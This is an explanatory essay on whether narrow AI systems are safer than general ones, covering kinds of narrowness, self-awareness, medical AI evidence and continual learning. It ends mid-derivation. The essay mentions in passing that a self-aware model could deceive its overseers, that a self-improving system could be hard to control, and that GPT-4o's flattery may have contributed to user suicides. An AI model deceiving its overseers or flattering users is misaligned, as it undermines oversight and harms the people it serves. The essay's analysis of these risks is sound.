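# Narrow machines that never stop learning, and the risks of optimising one task forever

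## What "narrow", "general" and "self-aware" mean

Narrow artificial intelligence is software that has learned to do one kind of task, such as playing chess, inspecting welds or reading X-rays. General-purpose artificial intelligence, the kind behind chatbots like ChatGPT and Claude, can take on a wide range of tasks, including many that nobody trained it for. Many people think narrow machines are safer and more useful, and want engineers to build them instead of general, self-aware machines. Others reply that a machine confined to one task can still do a great deal of unintended harm if it learns and optimises without limit.

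This is hard to settle partly because the terms are ambiguous. "Narrow" can describe what a machine is able to do, what it works towards, what it can act on, or what it learned from. "Self-aware" can mean having experiences, or just keeping track of oneself. People also use "learning" and "optimising" as if they were one process, but a machine can do either without the other.

### Objectives, training and policies

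An ordinary program is a list of instructions for a task. An AI system, as Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, draws the contrast, learns the task from data or experience. Almost all current systems do so with a neural network, a mathematical structure that holds a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Engineers pick a numerical score, the objective, and an algorithm adjusts the weights over and over so that the score improves. That process is training. For a network that labels photographs, the score might depend on the probability that the network gives to the correct label, and each round nudges the weights so that this probability comes out higher next time. If θ stands for all the weights and S(θ) for the score, one round of the simplest version is

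θ′ = θ + η ∇S(θ)

where ∇S(θ) is the direction of change that raises the score fastest and η is a small step size.

Engineers often use reinforcement learning to train machines that have to act. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) describes it as a loop in which the system observes its surroundings, takes an action and receives a number, the reward. The usual objective is the average total reward over time, J(π) = E[r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T], where r_t is the reward at step t and E is the average over random outcomes. Training produces the policy, π, which is the rule that maps each situation to an action.

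The objective and the policy are easy to confuse. An objective is a formula in the training code, while a policy is whatever habits of action training produced, and nothing guarantees that those habits will serve the objective in situations the training didn't cover. Aguirre's examples show how loosely the two can be connected. A Go-playing system works towards winning, which is also what its trainers scored. ChatGPT's trainers scored it partly on predicting text and partly on being helpful, but in any given conversation the goal comes from the user.

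A second gap lies between the objective and what people want. Engineers can't write "a healthier patient" or "a better-informed reader" into a training program as a number, so they use a proxy. This is a measurable quantity that stands in for the real aim, such as agreement with a radiologist's diagnosis or minutes spent reading. The proxy and the aim usually rise together at first, but they may not continue to.

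Learning changes the machine's weights. Optimising, in the sense that matters for harm, means acting on the world by picking whichever action the machine predicts will score highest. (Engineers also call training an optimisation, since it searches for better weights, which can cause confusion.) A chess engine with fixed weights optimises during a tournament without learning anything. A sales forecaster that refits itself every night learns, but it doesn't optimise in this sense because it only prints a number for a manager to read. A news feed that ranks posts by expected clicks and retrains on the clicks it gets does both, and each round of ranking shapes the data for the next round of learning.

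The same distinction comes up in *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), which discusses AIXI, a mathematical ideal of an agent that learns as well as any agent could. AIXI is a learning algorithm, so the paper points out that the fair comparison is with a language model's design plus its training procedure, scored over a whole lifetime of learning, and not with the finished model. A finished model whose weights stay fixed after release is a frozen system. A model that keeps changing its weights in use, with no planned end, is a continual learner, though stricter definitions of that term exist. Either kind can be narrow or general.

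### Four kinds of narrowness

The commonest use of "narrow" concerns competence. A system has narrow competence if it can do only one kind of task, and Aguirre's definition is of this sort: engineers train the system for one task or a small family of them, and must retrain it for anything new. Genewein and colleagues give the opposite notion some mathematical footing. They borrow a measure from Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, two of their co-authors, on which an agent's general intelligence is its performance across every task that a computer could simulate, with simpler tasks counting for more:

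Υ(π) = Σ_μ 2^(−K(μ)) V_μ(π)

The sum runs over tasks μ, where V_μ(π) is the policy's expected reward on a task and K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that specifies it. A perfect chess engine does well on a small share of these tasks and badly on nearly all the rest. Nobody can compute the measure, and Genewein and colleagues use it only for orientation, but on any such measure generality is a matter of degree. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel accordingly propose five grades, from mastery of a single game up to the whole range of human cognitive work. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions, records their objection to an earlier scheme with only the values "narrow" and "general". The objection is fair, because a self-driving car handles all the tasks that driving involves but nothing else, and neither label fits it well.

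A system has a narrow goal if it works towards a single outcome, however broad its abilities. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel contrast turning off a light switch with choosing the correct interest rate for a national economy. Each is a single goal, but choosing the interest rate requires forecasting, statistics and considerable political judgement. We can therefore infer almost nothing about how many skills a machine has from the fact that it has only one goal.

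A system's reach is the set of things in the world that its actions can change. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of the software tools that people connect to AI systems, contrasts a language model that describes investment strategies with an agent that carries out the trades. The two could be equally skilled and still differ in reach. Apollo Research, an organisation that studies risks from AI systems, uses the word "affordances" for the resources and opportunities a system has for affecting the world. It distinguishes affordances from capabilities and recommends an audit whenever someone proposes to change a system's affordances.

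Kasirzadeh and Gabriel grade systems on efficacy, which is close to reach. The grade combines how much a system can alter its surroundings with whether those surroundings are simulated, mediated (the system acts only through people) or physical. Full control of a simulation gets a 3 on their scale of 0 to 5, and so does a small, tightly constrained influence on the physical world. They offer these numbers as rules of thumb, and the equivalences are too rough to rely on heavily. The ordering still seems right, because a weak system that can act physically can matter more than a highly capable one confined to a game.

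Finally, people call a system narrow because its training data came from one domain or its trainers set it one exercise, but neither determines what the system can do. Aguirre notes that some commentators call language models narrow because their basic training consists of predicting words. He thinks this is misleading, since predicting text well takes many different abilities, and GPT-4 developed several that its trainers had neither intended nor foreseen. A single exercise, on data from many domains, produced broad competence. Training data can also be narrower than the system's job. A diagnostic network trained on scans from one hospital may make mistakes on scans from another hospital's machines.

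Four cases show that a system can fit one of these senses without fitting another. The chess engine and the protein-structure predictor are real kinds of system. The profit-maximising model is a general language model with an unusual instruction, and the paperclip machine comes from a thought experiment about a superhumanly capable system that endlessly makes paperclips.

| Case | Competence | Goal | Reach | Training data |
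|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess engine | One game | Win the game | The board | Chess positions and games |
| Protein-structure predictor | One scientific problem | An accurate structure | Only through scientists who use its output | Known proteins |
| General language model told to maximise one firm's profit | Broad | One number | Whatever accounts, tools and staff the firm connects to it | Text from nearly every field |
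| Imagined paperclip machine | Broad, by assumption | One count | Unlimited, by assumption | Unspecified |

All four have a narrow goal. The top half of the table differs from the bottom in competence and reach, and the two camps are usually talking about different halves. People who say that narrow machines are safe nearly always mean machines with narrow competence. Aguirre, for example, argues that a top chess program may make moves that no human could predict, but will not generally do anything except play chess. Meertens, Lee and Deroy (2026) similarly argue in *Just aware enough* that systems for a specific domain are easier to explain, monitor and regulate, because their scope and their standards of success are constrained. People who warn about a machine that pursues one thing for ever mean a machine with a narrow goal and broad competence, which belongs in the bottom half of the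 table.

A chess engine can be safe even if a paperclip machine would be dangerous, so someone can accept both the safety claim and the warning. The disagreement is over machines between these two cases, which the table leaves out. They are competent only in a narrow area, but they can have far-reaching effects and they never stop learning.

### Autonomy, generality and intelligence

Advocates of narrow machines usually call what they want to avoid "artificial general intelligence", or AGI. The term often means "AI at human level", which Aguirre finds unhelpful because people differ greatly in ability and machines already do better than them at some things and worse at others. He defines AGI as the combination of high autonomy (independence of action), generality (breadth of scope) and intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks). A diagram shows the three properties as intersecting circles,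 with AGI in the middle.

Keep the Future Human's *Engineering the future*, the chapter on what to build in place of AGI, pairs the diagram with a policy that treats systems with only one of the properties as the least problematic. An auction-bidding bot is autonomous but neither general nor very capable. A small language model is general but neither autonomous nor very capable. AlphaGo, the program that mastered the board game Go, is highly capable but narrow and easy to control. Systems with two of the properties are more widely useful but riskier. The chapter claims only that systems in the diagram's outer regions aren't inherently unsafe, not that they are safe. It compares them to a chainsaw, and inherently unsafe systems to a pet tiger.

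The scheme covers one of the four kinds of narrowness well, since generality is the opposite of narrow competence. Intelligence, as Aguirre uses the word, is depth of skill, which a narrow machine can have in abundance. Autonomy is how far a system acts without human direction. It differs from reach, because a program can run unsupervised for years inside a simulation. The circles don't represent a system's goal, training data or reach. A patient general-purpose helper and the paperclip machine could therefore sit at the same point in the middle, despite their different goals. Similarly, an auction bot stays in the harmless outer region whether it bids with a small sum or a pension fund.

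Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scheme does better here because it grades efficacy separately, alongside autonomy, generality and the complexity of a system's goals. They profiled four systems, all now old. A Waymo self-driving car scored 2 for generality, and ChatGPT-3.5, an early chatbot with no tools, scored 3. But the car, which could run somebody over, scored 4 on both autonomy and efficacy, while the chatbot scored 2 on both. AlphaGo tied on autonomy with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a later chatbot that could operate software tools, but AlphaGo was harmless because its efficacy was only 1. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel add that a profile belongs to a deployment and can change when somebody gives the same model new tools. Keeping a machine narrow therefore does not guarantee safety, since its reach can grow while its competence stays the same.

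### Two senses of self-awareness

In this argument, people usually treat being "self-aware" as the mark of a dangerous machine. The term can mean that the machine has conscious experience of itself, or that it has a usable model of itself and its situation, whether or not it feels anything. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the two. It uses "phenomenal consciousness" for subjective experience, and "access consciousness" for the state in which information is available across a system for reasoning, report and the control of action. It says a system has "self-consciousness" if it models itself as an object distinct from the rest of the world and is aware of doing so, and it treats whether any feeling accompanies this as a further question.

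*The Reasoning Trap* (2026) divides the usable kind of self-awareness in language models into five levels. At the first, a model can identify itself as an AI. At the second, it can tell a test from real use, and at the third, it understands how its developers trained it. At the fourth, it reasons about what its outputs will mean for its own future, including its modification or deployment. At the fifth, it predicts its own behaviour and the limits of its own reasoning. None of these levels refers to experience. *Marti-5* (2025) describes a system with an explicit, inspectable self-model, but does not claim that the system has felt self-awareness. The self-model depends on the system's own state being visible in its sensory input, as it is in a video game or a robot's body. The experiments in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) arguably give evidence of a form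 of access consciousness, but the paper says explicitly that they do not bear directly on phenomenal consciousness.

A general machine may not need to know itself, even in the usable sense. *Know Thyself?* (Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tested one ingredient of this self-knowledge, whether a model can recognise its own writing. Ten general-purpose language models wrote 2,000 short texts between them, a tenth each, and the study then asked each model whether it had written a given text. Answering "no" every time would have been right 90 per cent of the time, but the models averaged 82.1 per cent on texts of about 100 words and 72.3 per cent on texts of about 500. When they had to pick the author from a list of all ten, they were right between 10 and 11 per cent of the time, about the same as guessing. Most models never named themselves, and on the longer texts 97.7 per cent of all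 picks went to models of the GPT or Claude families.

This result applies to models from 2025, and later ones may well do better. Recognising one's own prose is also only part of self-knowledge, and the same models could generally say which family they belonged to. Still, they were general and lacked this ability, which shows that generality does not guarantee every kind of self-knowledge. Narrow machines can also have self-models. A delivery robot that tracks its own position and battery, for example, has a small but adequate model of itself. Meertens and colleagues define awareness as the ability to process, store and use information for goal-directed action, and they apply the term to specialised systems such as swarms of firefighting drones.

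There is much less evidence about experience. Chandaria and colleagues hold that consciousness and intelligence are independent in principle, so a system might solve hard problems without feeling anything, and a simple organism might have vivid feelings but little ability to solve problems. They built a model to show how opinions on particular cases depend on theory. It describes a system at five levels, from outward behaviour down to how an organism is bound up with its surroundings. The overall credence that the system is conscious is a weighted average, Σ wᵢ P(Cᵢ | E), where P(Cᵢ | E) is the probability of consciousness judged at level i from evidence E, and wᵢ is one's confidence that level i is the one that matters.

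With equal weights, a fly scored 0.913 and a thermostat 0.000. A language model scored 0.397 on an optimist's reading of the evidence and 0.005 on a sceptic's. Shifting weight between the coarse and fine levels moved the optimist's figure from 0.793 down to 0.099. The inputs were made up for illustration, so these scores are not estimates, but they show that an assessor can rank a fly far above a language model that can write essays without making an arithmetic mistake.

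Chandaria and colleagues also give the best reason not to rely too heavily on this independence. Many features that theories of consciousness treat as signs of it, such as a model of the world, a model of oneself and the monitoring of one's own thinking, would also make a system more generally intelligent. Consciousness and general intelligence might therefore arrive together in practice. They concede that the animal evidence for such a link is partly circular, since people tend to judge an animal conscious because it seems clever. The two may be correlated, but this is far from showing that one entails the other.

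A usable self-model matters for safety. *The Reasoning Trap* places the critical concern at its two highest levels, where a system could behave strategically and deceive the people overseeing it. But that is only one of several routes to harm. The algorithms behind addictive feeds, which Keep the Future Human lists among the serious risks of AI tools, can do harm just by predicting what will hold a person's attention and showing it. A medical device that gives drugs directly to patients can do harm with even less capability if its measure of success is slightly wrong and nobody checks the dose.

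## The case for narrow machines, premise by premise

The case for building narrow machines instead of general, self-aware ones has four premises.

1. A narrow system fails only within its task.
2. Engineers can test a narrow system thoroughly, because they know its inputs and what counts as a correct output.
3. Narrow systems can deliver most of the benefits that people want from AI.
4. Generality, autonomy and self-awareness add danger without adding any value that people need.

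The argument depends as much on its claims about usefulness as on those about safety, because a hospital or an army won't give up a general machine for a safe one that does very little. Nobody defends the argument in exactly this form. Its best-known advocates rely on different premises, and they don't all mean the same thing by "narrow".

Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, wants to build a restricted kind of superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human performance). *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (Suleyman, 2025) describes systems that address particular problems, tend to stay within one domain and have limited autonomy. His main worry is control. Every laboratory and government would have to keep containing a system that keeps improving itself, in perpetuity, and he has met nobody with a reassuring account of how to do that. He thinks a series of domain-specific systems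 would make the problem less severe, and hopes they would avoid some of the risks. In January 2026, according to NDTV Profit's *You Can’t Steer Something You Can’t Control, Says Microsoft AI CEO* (2026), he argued that developers must be able to enforce limits on a system before they try to give it good values. He has called a superintelligence that improves itself and sets its own objectives "the anti-goal".

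Roman Yampolskiy, a professor at the University of Louisville, comes closest to accepting the whole argument. In a talk in Seoul that Viet Nam News (2026) reported, he said that a narrow system usually fails within a limited task, while a general agent can fail in many areas and in ways its developers can't predict. He said narrow tools could still bring much of the financial and scientific benefit of AI, and gave protein folding as an example. He would regulate such tools as little as possible, as long as people choose to use them and the tools don't harm anyone else. He would not build superintelligence until somebody knows how to control it, and he doubts anybody ever will.

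Aguirre thinks the worst danger comes from AI that combines autonomy, generality and intelligence. He argues that "Tool AI", which doesn't combine all three, can give humanity almost everything it wants. His tools include some general systems, as long as they are passive or fairly weak.

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) proposes that AI should take the form of services, such as translating a document or designing a spacecraft. Each service does a bounded task with bounded resources in a bounded time. Drexler's position is quite different from the popular one because he doesn't require the system to be ignorant of everything outside the task.

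Relins and Birks (2026), two University of Leeds researchers who study policing, give the fullest defence of testing. In *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, they recommend that public bodies prefer a narrow tool wherever one is viable, and that police forces pause operational use of general-purpose AI until there is enough evidence about how it behaves in police work.

### Failing only within the task

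The first premise is clearly right in part, because a system can't make a kind of mistake it has no means of making. Software that reads mammograms can miss a tumour or flag healthy tissue, but it can't empty a bank account. An AI agent with access to a person's email, passwords and bank can do much more, which is why Yampolskiy advises against installing one with access to everything.

However, this limits only the kinds of error a system can make. How much harm an error does depends on the system's reach and on what people do with the output. Relins and Birks make this point about general-purpose tools in police forces. A machine-written incident summary may look like a minor convenience, but a supervisor might rely on it to decide whether to escalate a concern about somebody's safety.

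The same thing could happen with a narrow tool. Suppose a police force buys software that predicts how many calls will come from each district, and uses it to plan shifts. Officers then begin to treat a high number as a reason to stop people who live there. The software is still doing its one task, perhaps accurately, but people are using the result for another purpose. Narrow competence can't prevent this, because the software doesn't control who reads its predictions.

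Misuse is a harder problem for the premise because the model doesn't fail. If somebody asks a model for a more dangerous virus and gets one, the model has succeeded at its task, so the premise could be true of that model without protecting anyone. Transformer's *AI doesn’t need to be general to be dangerous* argues that a malicious expert could develop a new biological weapon with a model that is powerful only in biology, and that damaging cyberattacks don't need general intelligence either. Because AI progress has been uneven, the first society-wide harms could come from systems that are superhuman in one dangerous area and mediocre at everything else.

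This argument is hypothetical, and the article gives no case of a narrow biological model causing such harm. Some of its examples also fit the point badly. A beginner trying to build a radioactive bomb would need explanations, answers to questions and help with mistakes, which a general chatbot is better suited to provide than a specialised predictor. Another example is GPT-4o, whose flattery of users may have contributed to several suicides, but it was a general model. The objection is strongest when the user is already an expert, because the expert can supply all the planning and practical skill that the tool lacks, so that together they are fairly general.

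Defenders of narrow machines mostly concede this. Aguirre would license AI in tiers that track general capability, but he adds in a note that an expert virology system should probably go in a higher tier even if it is narrow and passive. He would also restrict the public release of powerful tools, because users can strip out the safeguards. Drexler lists help for bad actors among the risks of AI services. Yampolskiy proposes light regulation only for tools that don't harm other people, so a tool for designing pathogens would presumably not qualify. The remaining claim, that a narrow machine is unlikely to do something far outside its job that nobody asked for, is important but weaker than the one people usually make.

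### Testing against known answers

To build a narrow system, engineers have to define the task in advance and collect examples with the right answers attached. Relins and Birks argue that this work is also what makes safety checks possible. If f is the system and the engineers hold back n examples, with inputs x₁ to xₙ and correct answers y₁ to yₙ, the measured error rate is

error = (number of cases where f(xᵢ) ≠ yᵢ) / n

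Testers can calculate a narrow machine's error rate separately for men and women, or for different ethnic groups, to look for bias. They can also vary one part of the input at a time to see how it affects the output. Because the output is only a score or a category, it is fairly clear where the machine's contribution ends and a person's responsibility begins. Test results also carry over from one place to another, since a face-matching system does much the same job in different cities.

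Relins and Birks think that general-purpose models undermine all of this. A free-text analysis of a case has no single correct version to compare it with, and it can mislead by leaving something out even when every sentence is true. A person can't properly check a long summary without reading the original documents, which is the work the machine was supposed to save.

The case for narrow systems is good here, but "thoroughly" is too strong. A measured error rate applies only to situations like the ones tested, and even there, rare failures are hard to rule out. If a system passes n independent tests without an error, the standard 95 per cent upper limit on its failure rate is about 3/n, so a million perfect results are still consistent with a failure rate of about three in a million.

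Driving is one task by name, but nobody can list everything that might appear in front of a car. Aguirre notes that fairly small AI systems can drive with fair reliability, but that driving reliably enough for public roads takes extensive knowledge of the world. Drexler gives the example of a child chasing a ball, which is rare on roads and common in playgrounds, so a system that has learned only from roads may not predict it. Restricting a machine's knowledge can therefore make it worse at its one job, and more dangerous. The premise holds for a board game, and approximately for X-rays from a familiar scanner, but much less well for tasks in the open world.

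A system is also not safe just because engineers can test it. Relins and Birks acknowledge narrow AI's poor record in criminal justice, citing research on face analysis, software that predicts reoffending, and predictive policing. Testing helped researchers find the faults in such systems, but it did not guarantee that anyone would find them before the police or the courts started using the software.

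Continual learning raises a further difficulty because a test result applies only to the weights that the engineers tested. Relins and Birks observe that approval of one version of a general-purpose model is no evidence about its successors, because retraining can change how it behaves. The same is true of a narrow system that retrains itself every night. Drexler's services mostly avoid the problem because he separates learning from use. Developers pool the experience of many deployed machines, train a new version centrally and test it before they release it. The argument from testing therefore supports narrow systems that are frozen, or that change only when somebody has checked the change, much more strongly than it supports narrow machines that never stop learning.

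### Most of the benefits

Some narrow systems are already extremely useful. Aguirre points out that systems for recognising speech, playing games or making scientific predictions can outperform people while using little computing power. AlphaFold, the protein-structure program from Google DeepMind, used about a hundred-thousandth of the computation that went into GPT-4.

The best evidence of practical benefit is in medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, finds that evidence in breast screening and colonoscopy, where researchers have run randomised trials. The largest breast-screening result comes from Sweden, where Gommers, Hernström and colleagues randomly assigned 105,934 women to a control group or an AI group between April 2021 and December 2022 (*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, 2026).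 Two radiologists read each mammogram in the control group, as is standard, while in the AI group software scored each examination for risk and marked suspicious areas. After 19 exclusions, the AI group had 53,043 women and the control group 52,872 (The ASCO Post, *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*).

The software was narrow in what it could do, and it didn't diagnose anybody by itself. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* identifies it as Transpara, a convolutional neural network, which is a common design for analysing images. Examinations with low or intermediate scores went to one radiologist, and those with high scores went to two.

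The trial measured sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening catches:

sensitivity = D / (D + I)

D is the number of cancers found at screening, and I is the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear result and before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. Sensitivity was 80.5 per cent with AI (95 per cent confidence interval 76.4 to 84.2) and 73.8 per cent without it (68.9 to 78.3). Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom screening cleared, was 98.5 per cent in both groups. According to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, the radiologists' reading workload fell by 44 per cent.

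The result for the main outcome, interval cancers, was less dramatic. There were 82 in the AI group (1.55 per thousand women) and 93 in the control group (1.76 per thousand). The ratio of the two rates was 0.88, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. Gommers and colleagues showed, as they had set out to, that AI support was no more than 20 per cent worse on this measure, but they did not show that it was better.

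The higher sensitivity came mostly from finding more cancers at screening. Using the formula, the published figures imply that screening found about 338 cancers with AI and about 262 without it, a difference of 76, but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers. Most of the additional cancers would therefore probably not have been diagnosed before the next screening. Finding them early may help the patient, though some might never have caused any trouble. Sensitivity improved for invasive cancers but not for in-situ ones, which have not spread into the surrounding tissue. This is some evidence against the idea that the software was mostly finding harmless growths.

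A separate evaluation suggests that the result depends on how a clinic uses the software. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* compared an AI system with human readers on about 116,000 cases from five screening services. The system found 9.33 cancers per thousand women, and the first human reader found 7.54. But the system would have recalled 6.5 per cent of the women for more tests, compared with 5.5 per cent for the reader. For every thousand women, it would have found about two more cancers and recalled about eight more women who did not have cancer.

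So a narrow machine can be very worthwhile, especially when a specialist uses it and makes the decisions, but this doesn't show that narrow machines can provide *most* of what people want from AI. Relins and Birks expect that many cases will have no viable narrow tool, because the data don't exist, the task is too new or the cost is too high. Aguirre accepts that cures for many diseases would come later without AGI, and calls this a real drawback. The hardest cases for the premise are tasks such as diagnosing a patient from a vague complaint, where there is no single image to read.

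### Microsoft's diagnosis system

Suleyman's main evidence for domain-specific superintelligence comes from a task of this kind. He credits MAI-DxO, a Microsoft system, with 85 per cent accuracy on very difficult medical cases. The original paper, which he co-authored, shows how the system works.

In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) turned 304 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into an interactive test. The doctor or machine starts with a few sentences about the patient and can then ask questions, order tests or commit to a diagnosis. A language model with access to the full case file supplies the findings and invents plausible ones for tests that the original doctors never ordered. Another language model marks the final diagnosis, and the experimenters add up the cost of the tests.

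MAI-DxO takes this test by having one language model play five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of likely diseases, one chooses tests, one argues against the leading diagnosis, one objects to unnecessary expense and one checks for mistakes. In the main results, o3, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, plays all five. Microsoft did not retrain o3 for the job, and MAI-DxO does not change its weights. The system is specialised for medicine only through its instructions and the way it organises the discussion.

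| Who made the diagnosis | Correct | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| o3 with a short, simple prompt | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO with a budget | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| MAI-DxO without a budget | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| MAI-DxO, several panels combined | 85.5% | $7,184 |

The best version of MAI-DxO beat the physicians by 65.6 percentage points, and o3 by itself beat them by 58.7, so about nine-tenths of the advantage came from a general model with a simple prompt. This fraction is approximate because the machines' figures cover all 304 cases and the physicians' cover only the latest 56. With a model as strong as o3, the five-doctor panel mainly saved money. In one case, the patient had drunk hand sanitiser in hospital. The panel asked about this before ordering any tests and reached the right diagnosis for $795, while o3 by itself spent $3,431 and got it wrong.

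Nori and colleagues attribute the high scores to the breadth of the models, which combine a generalist's range with a specialist's depth. This counts against Suleyman's case, because his best example of a domain-specific system does well largely by using a general model.

The comparison with doctors also has limits. The 21 physicians were all generalists, and they had to work without search engines, books or colleagues. They averaged about 20 per cent, which Suleyman describes as the point where human doctors "max out", but the best of them scored 41 per cent. None of the patients was healthy or had a harmless complaint, so the test couldn't measure false alarms. The mammography trial reported a much smaller improvement, but it is far better evidence that patients benefit.

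Relins and Birks classify a tool as general-purpose if it runs on a general-purpose model, however narrow the tool looks. They classify a chain of software the same way if a general-purpose model performs even one step. By this rule, MAI-DxO is a general system with a narrow job. Its developers can't argue that it is safe because it can't do anything else, since the model inside it can write a program or a legal letter if given other instructions.

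The rule seems right about what the system is capable of, but MAI-DxO also counts against part of Relins and Birks's case. They argue that accuracy loses its clear meaning with general-purpose models. The diagnoses in the MAI-DxO experiment had known answers, so the experimenters could measure a general model's accuracy. They also checked the automatic marker against physicians and found strong agreement. Whether a test is possible seems to depend more on the task than on the type of model. The engineers can't use this kind of test for the other things the model might do if it escaped the restrictions around its job.

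MAI-DxO isn't necessarily dangerous, either. In the experiment it could affect only a simulated case, and a hospital could let it suggest tests and treatments without letting it order them. Drexler recommends this kind of narrowness. He notes that a translation system might benefit from deep knowledge of history, psychology and engineering, even though its only job is to turn one text into another. Aguirre suggests a similar compromise, with developers spending half of a fixed computing budget on general training and half on a few specialised skills. Suleyman could defend MAI-DxO on these grounds, but its safety would then depend on people limiting its job and what it can affect, which is a weaker guarantee than its being unable to do harm.

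The experiment doesn't settle whether general models now beat specialised ones, because it included no specialised diagnostic system. But general models may have a practical advantage, judging by the history in the paper. Decades ago researchers built expert-level programs for kidney disease, pathology and trauma care. Few clinics adopted them, partly because experts had to supply detailed data linking each finding to each disease. A general model largely avoids that labour. Relins and Birks regard the labour as a safeguard, because it limits narrow systems to a number auditors can keep up with. They may be right, but it also means that for open-ended diagnosis the realistic choice may be between a general model and no machine.

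### What generality and autonomy add

Drexler gives the most careful defence of the claim that general agents add nothing of value. He argues that people value AI for the services it performs, and no single service needs every possible skill. People will keep wanting new services, but developing a service is itself a task that AI can increasingly do. A large collection of services could therefore do everything people wanted from AGI, without any of them needing to be an autonomous agent with open-ended goals.

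This is ingenious but partly true by definition. Drexler's collection is "comprehensive" in the same sense in which AGI is "general", so it includes any useful thing that AGI could do. The practical question is whether separate services would be as cheap and convenient as one general system. In 2019 Drexler doubted that there was much to gain from training one undifferentiated system on radically different tasks. MAI-DxO suggests that he underestimated this, since its five specialists are all the same general model. His point about agents holds up better. MAI-DxO is still a service that handles one case and stops, and nothing in its results shows that it would diagnose better if it had goals of its own.

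Suleyman's plans also suggest that he sees value in generality. Besides medicine and energy, he promises an AI companion for everyone who wants one, to help them learn, act and get things done, which isn't limited to one domain. *Microsoft May Launch Its Own AI Model This Year* (Outlook Business, 2026) reports his February 2026 prediction that AI would fully automate most white-collar tasks within 12 to 18 months. *Microsoft 2.5* (Foley, 2026) describes a Microsoft team that builds its own frontier models and tunes them for specific industries. All of this is consistent with wanting to keep people in control, but it is hard to reconcile with the view that nobody needs general machines.

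The dispute about autonomy is partly about what counts as a need. Yampolskiy wants AI to support workers and complains that developers are building a "drop-in employee" instead. An employer might reasonably reply that such an AI is valuable because nobody has to supervise every step, and companies have strong commercial reasons to agree. Defenders of narrow machines can't just assert that this autonomy is unnecessary.

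Aguirre has a better answer, which doesn't require general agents to be useless. If they would bring an enormous benefit, we can wait until we can build them safely, and almost everyone will still enjoy it later. If we build them too early and lose control, we may not get a second chance. The weak point is "almost everyone", because anyone who dies during the wait of a disease the agents could have cured will miss the benefit. How much this matters depends on how long the wait is and how likely a disaster is if we don't wait, and people disagree greatly about both.

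None of these arguments depends much on self-awareness. Aguirre's definition of AGI doesn't mention it, and Drexler's concerns are about goals and autonomy. Suleyman comes closest to relying on it. Euronews' *AI could create a 'silicon species' that rivals humans, Microsoft chief warns* (2026) reports his criticism of Anthropic, the company behind Claude, for treating AI like an ethical human, which he fears could lead to technology that nobody can control. But his warning is about how a company shapes and treats its systems, and it could be correct whether or not those systems are conscious. Advocates of narrow machines could therefore drop self-awareness from the fourth premise without weakening their case much.

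A more serious objection is that the danger may come from the objective. Drexler's reassurance depends on tasks that end. He argues that a system with a bounded task has no need to protect itself or gather resources, however intelligent it is, and that stronger optimisation keeps it closer to the task. For example, if developers reward a translation system for good translations that use little computing time, spending time on anything else would lower its reward. Drexler does not extend this argument to goals that reach indefinitely into the future, such as making as much money as possible. He says that agents with such open-ended goals present particularly difficult problems, and he also worries about services that people find addictive.

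A narrow task can have no natural end. Making money and keeping people watching a video feed are both narrow goals that can be pursued forever, while translating a document ends, even though it takes more knowledge than choosing the next video. The four premises cover only whether a task is narrow, not whether it ends. Drexler's argument, if accepted, gives good reason to trust a very knowledgeable machine that finishes its job and stops, but not a much simpler one that has to keep raising one number for as long as it runs.

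## What it means to learn indefinitely, and why people want it

A machine can do one job forever without learning. A thermostat can keep a room at 20 degrees for decades by following the same rule. People want some machines to keep learning because the best way to do a job can change, as when spammers write new kinds of spam or the joints of a robot arm wear out. A machine that stopped learning when it was released may slowly get worse at such a job.

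### Problems whose best agents never stop

*A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Precup and colleagues, 2023) defines a problem as continual if its best agents never stop learning. Go isn't continual in this sense, because an agent that has mastered the game can stop learning and lose nothing.

To make "never stop" exact, they fix a basis, which is a set of unchanging policies. For a neural network, the basis could contain one policy for every possible setting of the weights. A learning rule σ selects a policy from the basis after each new experience. If h is the history of everything the agent has done and observed, the agent's behaviour is

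λ(h) = σ(h)(h)

Here σ(h) is the selected policy, which maps the same history to an action. The agent has stopped learning at h if one policy β in the basis matches it from then on, so that λ(hh′) = β(hh′) for every possible continuation h′. A continual learner never reaches such a point. So no policy in the basis is best for a continual problem, since an agent could otherwise settle on it and stop learning.

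Whether a machine counts as a continual learner depends on the choice of basis. If the basis includes the machine's whole way of learning as one of its policies, the machine counts as having stopped from the start. Abel and colleagues accept this but argue that engineers can't choose a basis freely, because memory and computing power limit the policies a machine can represent. This is a fair reply, but it means that nobody can identify a continual learner just by watching it. Abel and colleagues also prove that no general procedure can decide, for an arbitrary agent and environment, whether the agent will ever stop. An engineer can still make sure a particular machine stops by switching off its updates.

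In a simple experiment, two agents moved through a grid world that had ten versions, with different walls and rewards. At every step, the world had a one-in-a-thousand chance of switching versions, and the agents were not told which version they were in. Both used Q-learning, a standard method that keeps a running estimate of the reward each action leads to. One agent always moved its estimates by a tenth of the gap between them and the latest evidence, while the other gradually shrank that fraction to zero. Over 250 runs, the agent that kept the fraction constant earned more reward on average.

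### A sensor that jumps

A single sensor is enough to show why the size of the step matters. Suppose a machine has taken 1,000 readings, all of them 10, when the true value jumps to 20. If the machine keeps a plain average m, each new reading x changes it as follows, where n is the number of readings so far:

m ← m + (x − m)/n

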